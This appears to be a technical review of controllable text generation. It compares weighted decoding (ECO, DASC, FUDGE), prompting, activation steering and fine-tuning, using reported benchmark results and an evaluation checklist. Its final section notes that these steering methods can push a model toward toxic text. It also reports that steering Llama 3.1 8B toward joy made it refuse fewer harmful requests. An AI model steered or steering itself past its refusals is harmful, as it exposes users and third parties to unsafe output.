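A trade-off curve depends on a reliable measure of fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared several automatic measures with a large language model's fluency ratings, which they had checked against human ratings of about 1,200 texts. Across 48 combinations of model and control method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with rated fluency. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which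 is highly predictable and therefore has low perplexity. The share of distinct words in each text had a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency.

These findings support Shin and colleagues' decision to report a grammar score and Dist-n instead of perplexity. But neither measures whether a reply fits the conversation, so human ratings are still necessary.

### Human ratings

Three expert raters scored replies from Director with a fixed strength and from Director with ECO on a scale of 1 to 5. Shin and colleagues sampled 10 contexts for each attribute value, for a total of 60 for emotion and 40 for dialog act.

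| | Has the attribute: fixed → ECO | Interesting: fixed → ECO | Sensible: fixed → ECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 2.82 → 3.19 | 2.96 → 3.16 | 2.75 → 3.15 |
| Dialog act | 3.04 → 3.42 | 2.93 → 3.41 | 2.78 → 3.36 |

This is the only ECO test in which every emotion and dialog act counts equally, and ECO did better on all six ratings. The improvement in sensibleness is especially encouraging because the automatic grammar scores hardly changed.

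The human ratings also suggest that the automatic test overstated accuracy. With a fixed strength, Director scored 79.9% for emotion in the automatic test, but people rated its expression of the requested emotion at only 2.82 out of 5. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the low rating would be expected if Director did well on happiness and poorly on rarer emotions.

The samples are small. If we assume, plausibly, that ratings varied between replies with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.18 for emotion and 0.22 for dialog act, and most of the gains would be around two standard errors. Comparing replies to the same contexts could reduce the error, but this requires the individual ratings, which Shin and colleagues do not publish.

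They also do not report how often the raters agreed or whether the raters knew which system had written each reply. Raters often agree only modestly on such judgments. When two volunteers rated replies for Zhang and colleagues, their agreement on emotion was 0.55 on Cohen's κ, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their scores correlated at only 0.48 for how interesting the replies were and 0.44 for how sensible they were.

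### Tests of related methods in 2026

No independent team appears to have repeated ECO's experiments. The closest follow-up is by Zhou and Van de Cruys, who cite ECO and compare fixed and changing guidance in an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. They tested 500 examples per task, and the fixed strength was the best of those they tried. The table gives accuracy, then perplexity.

| Task | Fixed strength | Steadily decreasing strength | Learned schedule |
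|---|---|---|---|
| Include ten keywords | 71.4%, 61.3 | 66.2%, 89.2 | 74.6%, 56.2 |
| Shorten a sentence | 76.0%, 301.9 | 65.6%, 396.5 | 92.8%, 205.6 |
| Positive to negative | 99.0%, 184.7 | 98.4%, 164.9 | 99.4%, 145.2 |
| Negative to positive | 32.8%, 137.2 | 27.0%, 98.7 | 40.2%, 110.1 |

The learned schedule was better than the fixed strength on both measures in every task. The 3.2-point gain for keywords is within the margin of error, but the 16.8-point gain for sentence length is far outside it. Part of the advantage may come from training, because the reward used the same kinds of measures as the test.

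Changing the strength during generation does not always improve the trade-off. The steadily decreasing schedule was worse than the fixed strength on both measures for keywords and length, and for sentiment it lowered perplexity but also accuracy. The learned schedule was the same for every text within a task, so these results support changing the strength during generation but do not test whether it should depend on the individual text, as ECO's does.

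Another result makes it unclear whether ECO needs entropy. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that steering Gemma 2-2B away from toxicity at randomly chosen tokens raised perplexity and repetition less than steering at every token. The experiment used activation steering, and steering fewer tokens also weakened the effect at the same strength. Still, some of the benefit of a dynamic rule could come from leaving some tokens unsteered, regardless of which ones.

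One test is to record the strengths ECO uses in each reply and reapply them in random order. If the shuffled strengths work equally well, using entropy to decide where to steer more strongly does not help. Shin and colleagues did not include this control.

### A checklist for a sound test

A convincing comparison of fixed and dynamic strength would include the following:

1. **Balanced requests.** Ask for every attribute value equally often, preferably in the same contexts, as Zhang and colleagues did with eight emotions. With 500 contexts and six emotions, this gives 3,000 replies per system.
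2. **Simple baselines.** Report the accuracy of the unsteered model and of a system that always produces the most common attribute. For a dynamic rule, add the shuffled strengths.
3. **Accuracy for each attribute value.** Average these accuracies equally, so that happiness cannot hide a failure on fear. The original DailyDialog test set is too small for this, because one reply changes the accuracy for fear by 6 points. If a request has several attributes, also report how often all of them are present.
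4. **Separate data for tuning.** Choose λ on one set of contexts and report results on another. The DailyDialog validation set has only 3 utterances labelled disgust and 11 labelled fear, so it needs balanced requests too.
5. **Whole curves.** Run both methods at many values of λ, from no steering until the text breaks down, and compare their accuracy over the full range of acceptable fluency.
6. **Confidence intervals.** Resample the contexts many times and recalculate the difference between the methods each time. If 15% of replies are correct under only one method, reliably detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 3,000 replies, and a gain of 4 points takes about 700.
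7. **Human reading.** Show people both replies in random order without naming the systems, ask about the attribute and the quality separately, and report how often the raters agree. An automatic judge can cover more replies if people check a sample of its ratings. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) did this for fluency and found 73% agreement on a five-point scale, with most disagreements in the middle of the scale.

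## When to use classifier weights instead of prompting, training or activation steering

Weighted decoding needs a trained classifier, a tuned λ and control over every decoding step. A prompt such as "reply happily" needs none of these, so it makes sense to try one first. The other main options are training the model on labelled replies and activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it generates text. The choice depends mostly on how well the model follows instructions and whether the user needs to adjust the strength of the attribute.

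### Prompting on the models used to test ECO and DASC

Shin and colleagues compared ECO with a prompting baseline. They gave Llama 2 7B a DailyDialog conversation and told it to satisfy a condition that stated the attribute's name and value, without examples or a definition.

| Llama 2 7B on DailyDialog | Emotion accuracy | Dialog-act accuracy | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for emotion | 76.3% | – | 90.1 |
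| Director with ECO for emotion | 75.7% | – | 90.6 |
| Prompt for dialog act | – | 40.1% | 89.6 |
| Prompt for both | 58.7% | 29.6% | 85.2 |

For emotion, the prompt produced eight more correct replies out of 1,286, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and its grammar was slightly worse. The two methods were about equally good, and neither clearly beat a system that always writes happy replies.

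Shin and colleagues conclude that decoding methods are more useful than prompting, but their main comparison changes the model as well as the method. They compare the prompted model with the much smaller DialoGPT, on which Director with ECO reached 82.8%.

The prompt did poorly at controlling dialog acts and at controlling both attributes together. This may be partly because it used the technical term "commissive", and an instruction to promise or offer something might have worked better. However, Director with ECO also controlled dialog acts poorly when it steered Llama 2 on MultiWOZ.

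Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap on their Chinese conversations, where DASC's emotion accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than that of a prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The test favoured DASC because the classifier that judged the outputs had also labelled DASC's training data. They also used a single prompt template and expect more detailed descriptions to help.

### Prompting on instruction-tuned models

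Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024), prompting such models usually worked better than steering them. Three raters scored each text from 1 to 10 for the attribute. These are the results for Mistral 7B Instruct, with texts by one of the researchers as a human baseline:

| | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
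|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |

The prompted texts also had higher fluency ratings than FUDGE's on all five tasks, though small differences on any one task mean little because each had at most 50 test openings. Air-Decoding did worse than FUDGE. On the base version of Mistral, its texts scored 7.02 for positive sentiment, below the unsteered model's 7.26.

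Steering did better than prompting on one kind of rule, the number of sentences. NeuroLogic, which scores each candidate token by completing the text and checking the result, produced exactly two sentences every time, while the prompt did so 92% of the time. But the prompt was much better at keeping within a word limit.

In Lorandi and Belz's re-test, Llama 2 70B Chat, prompted without examples, had a sentiment accuracy of 90.7%, almost the same as GeDi's 91.2%. For topics, it reached only 55.6%, against 84.0% for GeDi and 62.0% for CAT-PAW. The judging classifiers had learned topics from a particular news collection, so they may have marked some on-topic prompted texts as off topic because they didn't resemble those articles. Still, GeDi steers GPT-2 XL, which is nearly 50 times smaller than Llama 2 70B, so weighted decoding can make sense when a large model is too expensive to run.

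Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, respond less reliably to prompts. *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024) tested five models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, most of them base models. On the openings most likely to provoke toxicity, a prompt left average toxicity almost unchanged (0.36 against 0.35). FUDGE lowered it to 0.29, but raised perplexity from 33 to 368. FUDGE also turned negative film reviews positive less often than the unsteered models did (30% against 37%), although it turned positive ones negative more often (43% against 21%). A classifier can therefore fail on models that a prompt barely controls, though a weaker setting might have damaged the text less.

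### A newer test of emotions

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on newer models. The tasks included describing current feelings, inventing memories and interpreting ambiguous situations. GPT-4o judged the emotion and rated the writing from 1 to 5. The table shows selected results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Method | Emotion accuracy | Fluency | Coherence |
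|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Activation steering, two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering, all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional text | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Prompting with examples gave the best balance of accuracy and text quality. Activation steering reached a higher accuracy only by ruining the text. The results were broadly similar on Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and human raters ranked the methods in much the same order. The study did not include weighted decoding.

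Prompting controlled intensity less well than activation steering did. Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" changed the perceived tone, but the amount of emotion in the text stayed about the same. With activation steering, the emotion grew steadily as the strength increased. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) also lists fragility and the lack of a numerical intensity control as weaknesses of prompts.

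Current models follow instructions much better than the ones in these tests, so prompting is probably an even stronger option now. On a capable model, the best remaining reason to use weighted decoding is that you can set λ to any value without rewriting the prompt. As the Qwen3-8B slider shows, this kind of control does not always require a trained classifier.

### Activation steering and its own dynamic strength

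Activation steering adds a vector to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. A common way to find the vector is to average the model's internal states over happy texts, do the same for other texts, and subtract. At each token, the system then computes

new state = old state + λ × vector

This λ multiplies a vector and isn't an exponent, but fixing its value causes the same problem. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues raised the strength from 0.55 to 0.80 in all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, emotion accuracy rose from 72.7% to 92.4% and fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4.

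Prompts act more selectively. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same replies through a model with and without a steering prompt and measured how much the prompt changed the model's internal state at each token. The change was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. They then trained a small function to predict a suitable steering strength from the internal state at each token. Their method outperformed existing activation steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

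Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a classifier to decide how strongly to steer. They call the method DSAS. At each token, a gate g between 0 and 1 estimates how much the internal state resembles the unwanted behaviour. When the steering method adds a vector, the rule becomes

new state = old state + g × λ × vector

With λ = 2, a harmless token with g = 0.05 would get a strength of 0.1, and a toxic one with g = 0.95 would get 1.9. Each steered layer has its own gate, a logistic regression trained on the average internal states of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

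The next table gives the toxicity of replies to prompts designed to provoke it. The researchers chose the strength that minimized toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by more than 3%.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed strength | With DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
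| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

These rows use a simple difference vector. With two other steering methods, DSAS also lowered toxicity on all three models, and it improved the trade-off over a range of strengths. In another test, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Steering at a fixed strength turned a story about an old man in a forest into a programming exercise. With DSAS it remained a story, even at twice the strength.

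DSAS's gate measures something specific to the attribute, unlike the model entropy that ECO uses. This makes DSAS a good fit for removing an unwanted attribute that appears occasionally. Adding happiness to a neutral reply is harder because the gate may have nothing unwanted to detect.

Activation steering needs access to the model's internal state, but it can work with a few dozen examples. How well it works depends on the attribute. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. A vector can strengthen a general tendency, but it apparently cannot supply the detailed knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

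### When a perfect classifier score means nothing

Any method that steers with a classifier risks satisfying the classifier without producing the attribute. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, found an extreme case in concept-bottleneck generation, where an encoder compresses a text into a short list of numbers called the concept code. Classifiers predict attributes from the code, and a language model learns to generate the text from it.

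When a user requests attributes, there is no text to encode yet, so the system has to construct a code. One obvious way is to adjust the numbers in the code until the classifiers report all the requested attributes. Bing and Shao did this for restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, gender style, cuisine and tense. The adjustment maximized the classifiers' scores, but separate classifiers measured an average accuracy of between 41% and 47% for the generated reviews on four models, close to the 42.5% expected by chance. A language model judged none of a sample of 20 to be fluent reviews.

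The adjusted codes were three to seven times farther from the training codes than codes that worked were. The classifiers still labeled them with high confidence, but the language model had never learned to generate text from codes that far away. Penalizing distance from the training codes raised accuracy to 57% on GPT-2 and 53% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Bing and Shao got better results with a simpler method, training a small network to predict the average code of texts with the requested attributes. With the same language models, accuracy rose to between 55% and 76%, even though this test used a combination of attributes absent from training.

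Weighted decoding is less exposed to this failure because it chooses among real tokens and multiplies the classifier's score by the language model's probability. Like the distance penalty, that probability keeps the output close to text the model is likely to generate. When λ is very high, the probability has almost no effect and attribute collapse occurs. In both designs, a high score from the steering classifier is not evidence that the method controlled the attribute.

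Reweighting tokens does not guarantee control either. Bing and Shao quote earlier results on the same four-attribute task, where FUDGE scored 41.7% on GPT-2 Medium, also about chance. CTRL, which trains the model with attribute codes, scored 68.3%.

### Training on labelled replies

A developer can instead fine-tune the language model on replies labeled with their attributes. The model then learns how people express an attribute in context, instead of having its word choices corrected afterwards. This fits the results for CTRL, which wrote more sensible replies than Director and DASC but controlled emotion less well. It also fits the results for conditional training, which handled questions more cleanly than weighted decoding.

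The main drawbacks of training are that it needs labelled data and computation, and must be repeated whenever the underlying model or the list of attributes changes. Weighted decoding needs labels too, so a lack of them is no reason to prefer it. Adapters reduce the computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used them for fine-tuning and could control intensity fairly smoothly by varying the number of training steps. But a user who wants several intensities would need a saved adapter for each one, whereas λ can change between replies without retraining.

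Training does not always give better control. In Lorandi and Belz's re-test, the best fine-tuned system was only 1.4 percentage points ahead of GeDi for sentiment and 0.3 points ahead for topic.

Training is better when many replies need the same few attributes, good examples are plentiful and quality matters more than adjustable strength. For example, a company whose support assistant should always sound patient has little need to adjust how patient it sounds. Training also avoids running a classifier at every token.

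### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| A capable model and a familiar attribute, such as a cheerful tone | A prompt with a definition and a few examples |
| A service that returns only finished text | A prompt |
| A small or frozen model that follows instructions poorly, with labelled texts available | Weighted decoding |
| A strength that users must be able to adjust | Weighted decoding or activation steering |
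| Access to the model's internal state but only a few dozen examples | Activation steering |
| The same attribute in most replies, with many good examples | Training |
| A rule that a program can check, such as rhyme | Weighted decoding with a FUDGE-style classifier |

A prompt is worth testing even when weighted decoding looks suitable, because the test takes little time. The prompt should describe the attribute in ordinary language. If it meets the required accuracy, a classifier adds work for little benefit.

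If a prompt isn't enough, the developer can keep it and add a classifier. In the earlier example, the dull token was ten times as likely as the happy one, and λ had to be above about 2.1 for the happy token to score higher. If a prompt made the dull token only twice as likely and the classifier's scores stayed the same, λ would only have to be above about 0.63. A lower λ also magnifies the classifier's errors less.

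Weighted decoding is a good candidate when all of the following hold:

- The system can read the model's token probabilities and choose each token itself.
- The language model has to stay unchanged, or is too small to follow instructions well.
- There are enough labelled texts, or a program can label generated ones.
- The strength needs to vary between users or replies.

Classifier weights are a poor choice when the attribute depends on how the whole text is planned, as irony does, or on facts the model has not learned. They can also make generation too slow. Ashok and Póczos left FUDGE and NeuroLogic out of their test of ironic stories for this reason. Director and DASC avoid most of this slowdown, but they require access to the model's hidden states.

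ECO is a refinement to try once a fixed λ works reasonably well. Its measured gains were mostly small, so it is unlikely to be enough when the classifier barely controls the attribute.

### The same method can add harmful attributes

Shin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both warn that weighted decoding can steer a model toward harmful text, and say that such uses should be restricted. Director made a chatbot's replies much safer by favouring tokens that its classifier scored as safe, and the same method would do the opposite if it favoured tokens scored as toxic. A public service can restrict harmful uses by offering a fixed list of attributes and capping λ, but neither measure stops someone who runs the model on their own computer.

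Steering toward a harmless attribute can also make a model less safe. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward joy, with either prompting or activation steering, it refused fewer harmful requests and became easier to manipulate into answering them. They recommend evaluating safety again after any change to the steering, which is sensible for weighted decoding too.
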